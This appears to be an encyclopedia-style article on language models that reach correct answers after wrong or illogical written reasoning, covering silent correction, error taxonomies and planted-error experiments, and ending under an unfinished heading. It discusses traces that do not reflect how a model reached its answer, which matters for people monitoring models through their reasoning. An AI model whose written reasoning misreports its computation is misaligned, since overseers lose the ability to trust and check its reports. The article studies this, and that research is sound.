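# Correct final answers after wrong or illogical written reasoning in language models

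## How a wrong step and a right answer can stand in the same text

A language model is a neural network that continues text. When a question takes several steps, most current models write out some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought or a trace, before they give a final answer. The answer is usually correct if the steps are, and wrong if they contain an error such as an arithmetic slip. But sometimes a model writes a step that is false, or that does not follow from anything before it, and still gives the right final answer.

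This matters because people read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. They counted 217 whose methods or safety arguments depend on the trace reflecting what the model computed. A trace is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. A trace with a wrong step and a right answer is an obvious place to look for unfaithfulness.

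Suppose a model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 15 pens and gives away 30 pens. The correct answer is 12 × 15 − 30 = 150. The model writes "12 × 15 = 170" and then "Answer: 150". Subtracting 30 from 170 gives 140, so the answer of 150 did not come from following the text.

### Writing one token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a single function $M$ applied over and over:

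$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the question, $S_k$ is the question plus the first $k$ tokens of the reply, and $\oplus$ means "append". The process has been compared to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person reads the whole board, thinks, and adds one word.

The person in this analogy reads the whole board, including the original problem. When the model in the pens example is about to write its answer, its context contains both "170" and "12 boxes of 15 pens". A forward pass can use the written product, recompute it from the question, or do some of both. The architecture doesn't force later text to follow a written intermediate result.

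The network can also use information that is not in the written text. During a forward pass, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every layer and token position. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each hidden state draws on the layer below, but only at its own position and earlier ones. The hidden states over "12 × 15 =" therefore do not change when the model goes on to write "170". If the network had computed 180 at the equals sign, that result is still there, and later positions can use it.

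The random draw is one way a network that had worked out 180 could still write 170. Say the network gave 180 a probability of 90 percent and 170 a probability of 3 percent (these figures are invented too). The program will occasionally pick 170 and write it into the trace. The network may instead have got the multiplication wrong, and the text would look exactly the same.

A model can reach a right answer after writing a wrong step even if, as Levy and colleagues insist, only the tokens persist from one pass to the next. They mean that the hidden states over the earlier text are a function of that text, so the network could rebuild them from scratch on every pass. Real systems store these states to save time, but the store holds nothing that the network could not recompute. A value can be recomputable from the text without being written in it, as 180 is from "12 × 15 =" for any network that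 can multiply.

There is experimental evidence that models use earlier hidden states when producing later tokens. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word the model had not chosen into its reply, then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also inserted a representation of that word into the hidden states at earlier positions, the model said the word was intentional. The word in the reply was the same both times, so the difference must have come through the hidden states.

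*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found something closer to an error signal. The models it studied carry an internal measure of how unlikely the latest token was given their own predictions, and this measure affects how widely they spread their probabilities over the next token. A stray "170" should raise it. The paper's two experiments did not involve arithmetic, though, so they show that this mechanism exists but give little evidence of how often a model uses it to recover from a wrong number.

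On long problems, the written trace does contribute to the answer, because information inside the network moves upward through the layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down. If a 40-layer network computes 180 in layer 30 but writes 170, a later position can use the unwritten 180 only from layer 31 onward, which leaves ten layers for the remaining work. It can use the written 170 from the first layer. Ten layers are probably enough for one subtraction but probably not for a twenty-step derivation.

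He and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the written reasoning. When they erased the traces of openly available reasoning models (models trained to write a long trace before answering) on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole trace. So on problems like these the models need the content of the trace, but this does not show that they need every number in it. A model can depend heavily on its trace as a whole and reach the right answer despite one wrong line.

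Written words also change the hidden states that come after them. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that when a model writes certain phrases, such as ones about recalling something, its internal representations shift before any of the specific information appears in the text. The "170" in the pens example is therefore an input to the answer, but other inputs can outweigh it.

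### A solution as a graph

To say exactly which step went wrong, it helps to draw the solution as a graph. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did this for multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. Every value in the solution is a node. The numbers in the question are the source nodes. Every other node $v$ has an operation $f$ and some parent nodes $u_1, \dots, u_j$, and its value is

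$$s(v) = f(s(u_1), \dots, s(u_j)).$$

The pens problem has five nodes. Three are sources, with the values 12, 15 and 30. The product node has the value 180, and its parents are 12 and 15. The answer node has the value 150, and its parents are the product and 30.

A trace gives a second version of this graph, filled in with the values the model wrote. Dziri and colleagues run two checks on each node of it. The *value* is correct if it matches the true graph. The *computation* is correct if the operation, applied to the parents' values as the model wrote them, gives the value the model wrote. A node is fully correct if it and all its ancestors pass both checks. The errors are then:

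- **Local error:** the parents have correct values, but the computation is wrong. "12 × 15 = 170" is a local error.
- **Propagation error:** the computation is correct, but at least one parent has a wrong value. "170 − 30 = 140" is a propagation error. The subtraction is fine and the result is wrong.
- **Restoration error:** the value is correct, but the computation is wrong. "170 − 30 = 150" is a restoration error.

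Calling a correct value a restoration error makes sense as a judgement on the step, because 170 minus 30 is not 150, even though writing 150 returns the trace to the right number. Dziri and colleagues found many restoration errors in two of their three tasks and took them as a sign of memorisation. The definition doesn't specify where the number came from, so a second slip that happened to undo the first would get the same label.

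Some errors fit none of the three types. "170 − 30 = 130" has a wrong parent, a wrong computation and a wrong value, and the definitions, read strictly, don't cover that combination. The scheme also needs a reference solution. Dziri and colleagues count a node that is absent from the true graph as having a wrong value. That is reasonable when the model has to follow a fixed procedure, but it would penalise a trace that correctly found 12 × 15 by adding 150 and 30. Free prose is also harder to classify because models skip steps. In the original pens trace, the model writes "Answer: 150" with no subtraction, so the reader has to supply the parents.

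Anyone grading a trace step by step has to decide how to label the steps after the first mistake. For example, "170 − 30 = 140" is correct arithmetic even if the 170 came from an earlier error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) handles this problem in its labelled dataset by discarding everything after the first incorrect step. This keeps the labels clean, but it also removes any restoration that follows a mistake.

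### The implied answer

The graph suggests comparing the final answer with the *implied answer*, which is the answer one would reach by following the written steps exactly, mistakes included. In the pens trace, the implied answer is 140. When the final answer is correct and the implied answer is not, the final answer does not follow from the written steps. If the two agree, a process that did just what the text describes would have reached the same answer, however bad the reasoning looks.

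A *silent correction* occurs when a model writes down a mistake, then drops it in later steps or the final answer without saying that anything was wrong. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model writes that the third side is 16 when it should be 13, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. It therefore gets the correct perimeter, 30, instead of the 33 that would follow from the written mistake.

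This example shows that we need a convention for working out the implied answer. The text contains both 16 and 13 for the same side, and a reader who took the most recent figure would get 30 and see no problem. The sensible rule is that a derived value stands until the trace derives it again or withdraws it. In the triangle example, the 16 stands because the trace never withdraws it and gives no derivation for the 13.

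Real traces are often less clear than either of these examples. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) presents a trace in which OpenAI's GPT-4o works on a word problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. The model calls the number in the basket y and writes "y = 2 × y", which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140, and it reaches the correct answer, 310. Taken literally, the first equation means the basket is empty, and carrying it forward would give 170. But by the rule above, the later value of y replaces the earlier one, so the written reasoning still leads to the answer given. The trace fits the definition of a silent correction, because the model wrote a false equation and dropped it without comment. However, "y = 2 × y" can also easily be read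 as clumsy notation for an idea that was right all along, in which case the model corrected only its algebra.

(Arcuschin and colleagues call this whole pattern, a mistake followed by an unannounced repair, a "restoration error", and cite Dziri and colleagues for the term. In the original definition the term applies to a single node, the one where the correct value reappears. It has that narrower meaning here.)

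In some traces, the written steps don't imply any answer to compare with the final one. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find all positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The model wrote that n = 1 works, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that careful examination had shown no solutions for any n of 2 or more. Its answer, n = 1, is correct, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out n = 2 or any larger n.

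An *illogical shortcut* is an invalid step that carries the trace to a correct answer the text has not derived, with nothing in the text to acknowledge that the step is invalid. There is no second number to check against, so the test has to examine the step itself. Arcuschin and colleagues first identify the critical steps, which are those the final answer depends on as the trace presents it, and then check whether each one follows. They note that a critical step in this sense may have played no part in the network's actual computation. They assume for the sake of argument that the trace is faithful and look for a contradiction. What such a contradiction proves about the origin of the answer depends on evidence from outside the text.

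The shortcut test is the weaker of the two because graders can sometimes disagree about whether a step in a competition proof is invalid, or valid but badly explained. Simple arithmetic, such as whether 170 − 30 is 150, leaves no room for that disagreement.

### Cases that only look alike

Many traces contain both an error and a correct answer, with no gap in the reasoning between them. Most rows below are variations on the pens problem.

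| What the model writes | Implied answer | Answer given | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 30 = 140. | 140 | 140 | A mistake carried forward |
| 12 × 15 = 170. Answer: 150. | 140 | 150 | Silent correction |
| 12 × 15 = 170. No, that should be 180. 180 − 30 = 150. | 150 | 150 | Acknowledged correction |
| 12 + 15 = 28. 12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150. | 150 | 150 | Error in an unused step |
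| 12 × 15 = 170. The shop gave away 20. 170 − 20 = 150. | 150 | 150 | Two errors that cancel |
| x = −5 (in truth x = 5). The question asks for the absolute value of x. | 5 | 5 | Error the question makes irrelevant |

Only the silent correction has a correct final answer where the written steps imply a wrong one. The implied answer is a better guide here than the error labels, as the row with two cancelling errors shows. Under Dziri and colleagues' definitions, the last step in that row is a propagation error because the subtraction is correct but its inputs are wrong, even though the result, 150, is right. The written errors are enough to explain that answer, since a process that multiplied badly and misread the question would produce exactly the same text and answer.

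The absolute value example comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who sorted the flaws in a small mathematical model's solutions with correct answers in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They have a related category for numerical coincidence, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. The method is invalid but does produce the right answer, so again the text could accurately record how the answer was reached. Irrelevant errors and coincidences together make up 37 of the 131 flaws they counted. A study that grouped together all correct answers with bad reasoning would include many of these cases.

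Unused steps are harder to separate from silently corrected ones than the table suggests. Arcuschin and colleagues told their automatic grader (a language model that judges the steps of another model's trace) to keep the two apart, but one of their published examples looks missorted. The question is how far outside the range of a dragon's fire Polly can stand and still hit the dragon with a javelin. The trace includes a remark that she needs to be at least 1 foot outside the 1,000-foot range, never returns to it, and correctly subtracts 1,000 from her 1,200-foot throw. According to the grader's own comment, the remark plays no role in the calculation, which makes the step unused by the researchers' definition. It also isn't obvious that the remark was a mistake.

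Differences in vocabulary also make results easy to misread. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied passage, reports that 49.5 percent of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the correct answer. *GRACE* calls a step unfaithful when it departs from the passage, for instance because the model relied on general knowledge instead. Such a step may be true, the answer may follow from it, and the trace may accurately describe the model's computation, so the 49.5 percent is not a rate of silent correction.

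In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between silent and acknowledged correction. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes a clear case of acknowledgement, in which Gemini 3 Flash continued a solution into which experimenters had put a wrong figure. The continuation labels the figure a typo and recomputes "$7 less than $40" as $33. Another trace in the same study opens with a proposal to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then continues correctly without identifying the mistake. This trace is harder to classify because its opening suggests that something may be wrong, but a reader would not learn what.

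Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked an automatic grader to label 15,336 continuations as silent or explicit recoveries. In each continuation, a model had not followed an error placed in its trace. Under four different wordings of the grader's instructions, the silent share of these same continuations ranged from 4.0 percent to 89.2 percent, so a percentage of "silent" corrections from an automatic grader means little without the instructions it received. Two human annotators using one fixed definition agreed on 97.4 percent of a sample of 500 continuations, so people can apply the distinction consistently once it is defined.

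## What models do when a mistake is planted in their reasoning

Most traces that end in a right answer contain no mistake, so researchers who want to see what a model does after one usually insert it themselves. They replace one step in a trace with a wrong one, called a planted error, then delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step did not determine the answer.

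In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test how much a model's answers depend on its traces. They collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each trace to contain a mistake. The first model then continued the trace from there, and the researchers checked whether its final answer had changed.

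In one question, 30 percent of "Huhulians" own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four, which is 7.2 percent. When a mistake planted in the reasoning changed 24 percent to 20, the model calculated 20 percent of 30 percent as 6 percent, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

Planted mistakes changed about 52 percent of answers on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only about 7 percent on the easiest school science questions, averaged over the positions of the mistake. The model answered 96 percent of those science questions correctly with or without a trace, so a mistake in the trace could do little damage. On AQuA, it scored 28 percent without a trace and 43 percent with one. The link between how much a trace helps and how often a mistake changes the answer isn't perfect, though.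 Mistakes changed about 31 percent of answers on a set of logic questions where writing a trace improved accuracy by only one point.

In this test, a model's answer can stay the same without a silent correction. The model may have corrected the mistake openly, or its original answer may already have been wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also follow the mistake and still choose the right option. In the Huhulian example, the mistake leads to 6, which is slightly closer to 7.2 than to 4.67, so a model that followed it exactly and picked the nearest option would have been right.

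### One wrong number in a word problem

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by using arithmetic questions with numerical answers and having people read the replies. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since replaced.

Each model first solved problems from four public datasets, with an instruction to think step by step. The researchers sampled 300 correct answers per model and dataset and kept the traces whose reasoning was valid. A program then changed one number in each trace and deleted all the text after it. People checked that carrying the altered number forward would lead to a wrong final answer, so any right answer counted as a recovery.

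The model then continued from the altered number. Three annotators shared the labelling of the recoveries. According to the paper's main text, a recovery is faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error, and unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without any text that identifies an error.

The first experiment varied the size of the error. The researchers added either 1 or 101 to a number the model had calculated. These are the results on MultiArith, a set of simple school problems, as percentages of all replies:

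| Model | Error | Recovered | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 77.3 | 72.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.4 | 4.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 96.5 | 3.1 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 45.5 | 6.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 91.7 | 17.6 | 74.1 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, on the other datasets too. On GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems, GPT-4's recovery rate rose from 79 to 98 percent, Opus's from 68 to 90 percent and Llama's from 32 to 79 percent. In a problem about small quantities, an extra 101 is easier to notice than an extra 1, which looks like an ordinary result. GPT-4 and Opus recovered at fairly similar rates, but the annotators labelled most of GPT-4's recoveries faithful and almost all of Opus's unfaithful.

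In the second experiment, the researchers used errors of 1 to 3 and tried to make the model expect mistakes. In one version, they replaced ten non-digit characters earlier in the trace so that the text looked badly typed. Opus's recovery rate rose from 69 to 100 percent on MultiArith and from 70 to 99 percent on GSM8K. GPT-4 and Llama improved by 5 to 10 points on the same two datasets.

Garbled letters contain no information about the correct number, so Opus must already have been able to reach the right answer on nearly all of these problems, including the 30 percent or so where it had followed the planted error. The typos apparently changed how much weight Opus gave the written number.

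In the other version, the researchers told the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. This increased overall recovery less. On MultiArith, Opus's recovery rate rose to 76 percent and GPT-4's rose from 78 to 82 percent, while Llama's showed no detectable change across the four datasets. The instruction did make recoveries labeled "faithful" more common, raising them from 3 to 17 percent of Opus's replies on MultiArith.

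The third experiment, on GPT-4 only, varied how much the surrounding text supported the correct value. A *copying error* changes a number that the question or the trace has already given correctly, so the model can look up the correct value. A *calculation error* changes a result where it first appears, so the model has to recalculate it. In a *propagated calculation error*, the wrong result appears twice. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95 percent of copying errors, 79 percent of calculation errors and 26 percent of propagated calculation errors.

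In one published example of a copying error, a farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre. The researchers changed the 5 to a 7 where GPT-4 had restated it. GPT-4 then multiplied 10 acres by 5 tons, got 50, and finished the problem correctly without mentioning the 7. This is a silent correction, and the question is an obvious source for the 5.

A model can also correct only part of a mistake, as GPT-4 did with a propagated error in the same paper. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to give Daisy $173, but when it added up the total it wrote 100 + 125 + 173 = 398. It had restored Samantha's amount without saying so and left Daisy's wrong. The correct total is $400, so this reply counts as a failure to recover. Counting right answers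 therefore misses unstated corrections of this kind.

### What the "faithful" label covers

The annotators used a broader definition of faithful recovery than the one in the main text. The paper's appendix lists five kinds of recovery, and Yee and colleagues grouped three of them as faithful: naming the error, redoing the calculation without comment, and writing the correct value straight after the wrong one without comment. Only the first meets the main text's requirement that the model explicitly identify the error. In the pens problem, "12 × 15 = 170 = 180. 180 − 30 = 150" would count as faithful, although the model never states that 170 was wrong.

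This grouping has some justification, because Yee and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it gives a valid argument for the conclusion, and a sum redone correctly in the written reasoning does support the answer. But a valid argument may not describe the process that produced the answer or include an acknowledgement of the mistake.

The published figures don't break the faithful group into its three parts, so the rate of silent correction is known only as a range. For errors of +1 on MultiArith, silent corrections made up between 5 and 77 percent of GPT-4's replies and between 62.5 and 67.4 percent of Opus's. Opus therefore mostly corrected without comment, whichever definition one uses. The apparent contrast with GPT-4 may be real, or it may be mainly a difference between redoing a sum in writing and going straight to the right value.

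Yee and colleagues tested a different grouping. They removed recoveries in which the model had first written something incoherent from the unfaithful group, and reached broadly the same conclusions. This doesn't settle the question, because the uncommented recalculations stayed in the faithful group.

The paper argues more broadly that faithful and unfaithful recovery come from distinct mechanisms. Its discussion says that whatever raised one rate lowered the other, but the results don't show this for every model. When the error grew from 1 to 101, both of Llama's rates rose (see the table above). On GSM8K, both of GPT-4's rates fell as the evidence for the correct value got weaker. Recoveries labelled faithful fell from 58 percent for copying errors to 52 percent for calculation errors and 13 percent for propagated errors, while those labelled unfaithful fell from 37 to 27 to 14 percent.

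The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that the two rates changed by significantly different amounts in most of the comparisons. Two mechanisms would explain this, but so would a single process that recovers the value, if the tendency to write about the recovery varies separately between models and prompts. The two rates are also linked by arithmetic. Because GPT-4 recovered from every +101 error on MultiArith, any rise in one rate there would require an equal fall in the other.

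### When the written mistake wins

GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems with a propagated error planted in the reasoning, even though it had solved all of them before. The model can evidently rely on a wrong number in the written reasoning instead of doing a calculation it is capable of.

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found cases where reasoning models repeated a planted mistake. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and changed one or more digits in its final results. They then gave R1 the original question followed by the altered reasoning, which the prompt introduced as the model's previous thought. For the problem 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, they changed the correct product, 159,973,388,714,262, to 159,973,389,714,262. R1 worked through the multiplication again and correctly reached the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 +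 38,697,082, but wrote the altered product as the sum.

This is the reverse of a silent correction. The written steps imply the right answer, but the model gives a wrong one that it took from somewhere else. Here we know the source because the researchers planted the wrong answer.

Cui and colleagues score each test with

$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C},$$

where $D_T$ is the number of digits they changed and $D_C$ is the number of changed digits that turn up in the model's output. If they change one digit, the score is 1 when the model adopts it and 0.5 when it does not. On word problems with one changed digit, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini averaged 0.5. Kimi and Doubao still averaged 1 when the prompt said that the previous thinking was wrong and that they should ignore it.

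The study used only six word problems, so the differences between models mean little. It also used R1's reasoning for every model, so the "previous thought" was the model's own only for R1. Still, the study shows that a false result can persist despite both a correct recalculation and an explicit warning. As in Yee and colleagues' experiments, models generally resisted larger errors more easily.

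How often a planted error leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model. Jia and Mu tested Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, using only problems it had solved correctly before they altered its reasoning. Wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9 percent of continuations on GSM8K and 64.5 percent on multistep arithmetic, which consists of long expressions with nested brackets. These figures don't depend on how a grader distinguishes silent from acknowledged correction, since they only require deciding whether the error carried through to the answer.

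The difference makes sense if the model has to recompute whatever the planted error replaced. A step in a school word problem needs one or two operations on numbers in the question, which the model can probably do in a single forward pass. A long expression needs many intermediate results, and if one of them is written incorrectly, the model may have no easy way to recover it. Planted errors also did more damage early in a trace than late. Across all the datasets, errors planted a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for errors planted three quarters of the way through.

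Jia and Mu found almost no effect of error size, which seems to conflict with Yee and colleagues' results. Adding 1 to a number or doubling it changed the rate of wrong answers by at most 4 points within a task. But doubling a small number often gives another plausible number, whereas adding 101 to it usually doesn't. Gemma-2-9B is also much smaller than GPT-4 or Opus, and may be worse at detecting an implausible value.

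It also matters whether the mistake appears as the model's own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models that were not trained as reasoning models the same error in two places: in the user's message, or at the start of the model's own reply. He defines a model's "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

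On average, the models' recovery rate was 64.5 percent lower when an error was in their own reply than when the same error was in a user's message. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 60 percent of errors in a user's message would recover from only about 21 percent of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, so a lack of knowledge was not the main cause of the failures.

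Tsui traces this to the examples used in training. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

### Planted errors in reasoning models

Reasoning models recover much more often than other models, at least when the error appears partway through their own work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the original model finish. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4 percent correct without an error to 43.1 percent with one. Command R7B, the smallest model, fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning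 model, fell only from 96.4 to 89.3 percent.

QwQ 32B Preview, the other reasoning model in the study, got 66.4 percent of the problems right when the error was in an opening it had written itself, but only 24.0 percent when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found in the replies that QwQ often failed to start its usual checking when it was continuing in an unfamiliar style.

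An incorrect first step can make even reasoning models less accurate. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that most of the openly available reasoning models it tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percent in accuracy when their thinking began with an incorrect step. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a very large model, did not lose accuracy.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the most extensive test. The researchers altered the traces of nine reasoning models at five points, on competition mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models could solve. Some alterations were wrong steps or invented mathematical facts. Others were harmless, such as a paraphrase, or irrelevant, such as a Wikipedia paragraph. They sampled eight continuations from each altered trace and counted a model as robust if at least five were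 correct. By this measure, the models recovered almost every time in most conditions, and the smallest model did worst. Two of the strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five planted wrong steps.

Many of these recoveries were visible in the written reasoning. In a problem that involved multiplying a two-digit number by 9, the researchers inserted a false rule for doing so. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs replied "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. After interventions in general, sentences expressing doubt became more frequent, then returned to their normal level within about five sentences. Wrong steps lengthened the rest of the reasoning by roughly 9 to 32 percent in most models, and by 390 percent in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

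The results for wrong steps should be read with some caution, because a language model wrote those steps and they may not all be wrong. The paper's example of a wrong step, for the same two-digit problem, says that the new number is 500 plus the original and that this is 12 less than nine times the original, which correctly restates the problem. A model doesn't have to recover from a step like this, so any others like it would make the results look better than they should. The invented rule in the other example is false, however.

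Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that recoveries in closely related models were mostly silent, meaning that the final answer was correct even though the thinking had reached a wrong conclusion. They used GPT-5 to write an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it at the start of the model's thinking. They graded the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer separately. In one case, the error led to a total of $20 in the thinking, but the model gave the correct answer, $18.

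Three models distilled from R1 gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 55 to 78 percent of GSM8K cases, and in 41 to 59 percent of cases on a harder set of mathematics problems. They openly corrected the error in less than 6 percent of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it much more often, in 42.7 percent of GSM8K cases and 81.9 percent of the harder ones. It gave the right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1 and 10.8 percent, respectively.

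One explanation is that the models remembered the answers to well-known problems, but the effect persisted on new, unpublished problems that Phan and colleagues had written. Another is that the models ignored the faulty thinking and solved the problem again when writing the answer. The effect also persisted when the researchers hid the question, and they take this as evidence against this second explanation. However, a trace normally repeats the numbers in the question, so the models could still have solved the problem from those.

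The 14-billion-parameter R1 model corrects itself aloud in von Recum and colleagues' study but almost never does in Phan and colleagues' study. The problems differ, but silent recovery was also common on Phan and colleagues' harder set, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The style of the preceding text may matter more. Von Recum and colleagues mostly placed errors inside long traces that the model itself had written, full of its usual hesitations, while Phan and colleagues opened the thinking with text by GPT-5. QwQ's trouble with another model's text also suggests that style matters, as does a paraphrasing test by von Recum and colleagues. Rewriting the earlier trace in a more confident style halved the rate of sentences expressing doubt that followed, from 15.3 to 7.6 percent, and produced the most consistent drop in accuracy of any intervention.

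### The model did not make the planted mistake

In most of these experiments, the researchers started with a trace in which the model had got the step right. In the pens problem, they would change "12 × 15 = 180" to "12 × 15 = 170". If the model had computed 180 at the equals sign, its hidden states still hold that result. The model has no mistake of its own to detect, so to recover it only has to give the written 170 less weight than the 180 it computed.

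If the model writes 170 on its own, its calculation most likely went wrong, and repeating it may give 170 again. That is less likely if the 170 came from an unlucky random draw. A planted error is much more like an unlucky draw than an ordinary miscalculation.

Yee and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token, so each number they planted replaced the model's first choice. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the models would have been unlikely to write the inserted errors, and that this may make recovery artificially easy.

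Models may be worse at catching their own errors than planted ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They might have caught more under other conditions, but this is far below the near-complete recovery that reasoning models show after planted errors.

Phan and colleagues compare unedited traces with planted-error traces from the same models. In the unedited traces, wrong thinking followed by a right answer made up at most 1.9 percent of cases, partly because the thinking was rarely wrong. A fairer comparison includes only traces whose thinking reached a wrong conclusion. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K, these were 17.5 percent of unedited traces, and about one in nine of them ended in a right answer. With planted errors, the R1 models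 gave a right answer after wrong thinking in more than half of all cases. The gap is still large, but the two groups of problems are not equally hard, because the model's own mistakes are concentrated on problems that are hard for it, while errors were planted in every problem.

Yee and colleagues also examined 74 traces in which GPT-4 had made reasoning errors on its own. Only seven contained a calculation error that carried through the reasoning, the kind their experiments were designed to imitate. Planted arithmetic slips may therefore be a poor guide to the mistakes that models usually make.

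Jia and Mu point out about their own results that a model can ignore a corrupted trace even if the trace it would have written was faithful. When a model ignores a planted 170 and answers 150, its original trace, with its 180, may have accurately described what the network computed. Ignoring the planted error shows that the answer did not depend on that written number, but it doesn't show that the model's own traces misreport how it reaches its answers.

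Silver and colleagues suggest a more realistic version of the experiment, in which the planted error is a wrong continuation that the model is likely to generate. They could not run it because the services they used to access the models did not provide token probabilities.

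## Silent correction in traces nobody has edited

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections of models' own mistakes in ordinary answers to three standard sets of questions: 8,792 school word problems from GSM8K, 12,500 harder high-school problems from MATH, and 1,761 mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Five non-reasoning models from 2024 answered every question once, producing about 115,000 responses. That was too many to read, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an automatic grader.

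The grader first checked each final answer, and only responses with a right answer went further. It then judged whether each step was correct. Next, it read all the steps together and sorted the faulty ones. A faulty step was "unused" if the final answer didn't depend on it, "incorrect" if later steps clearly used its result, and "unfaithful" if a later step or the answer silently corrected it. The grader then re-examined each supposedly unfaithful step on its own, and finally checked whether the step was critical to the answer. These are the responses that were still flagged at the end, with their share of each model's correct responses:

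| Questions | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 (0.00%) | 6 (0.08%) | 1 (0.01%) | 3 (0.04%) | 9 (0.12%) |
| MATH | 48 (0.44%) | 110 (1.14%) | 178 (1.85%) | 207 (1.97%) | 195 (2.07%) |
| MMLU subsets | 3 (0.22%) | 9 (0.70%) | 15 (1.12%) | 13 (0.94%) | 28 (2.14%) |

For all five models together, that is roughly one correct response in 2,000 on GSM8K and one in 70 on MATH.

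### A correction or a slip in writing?

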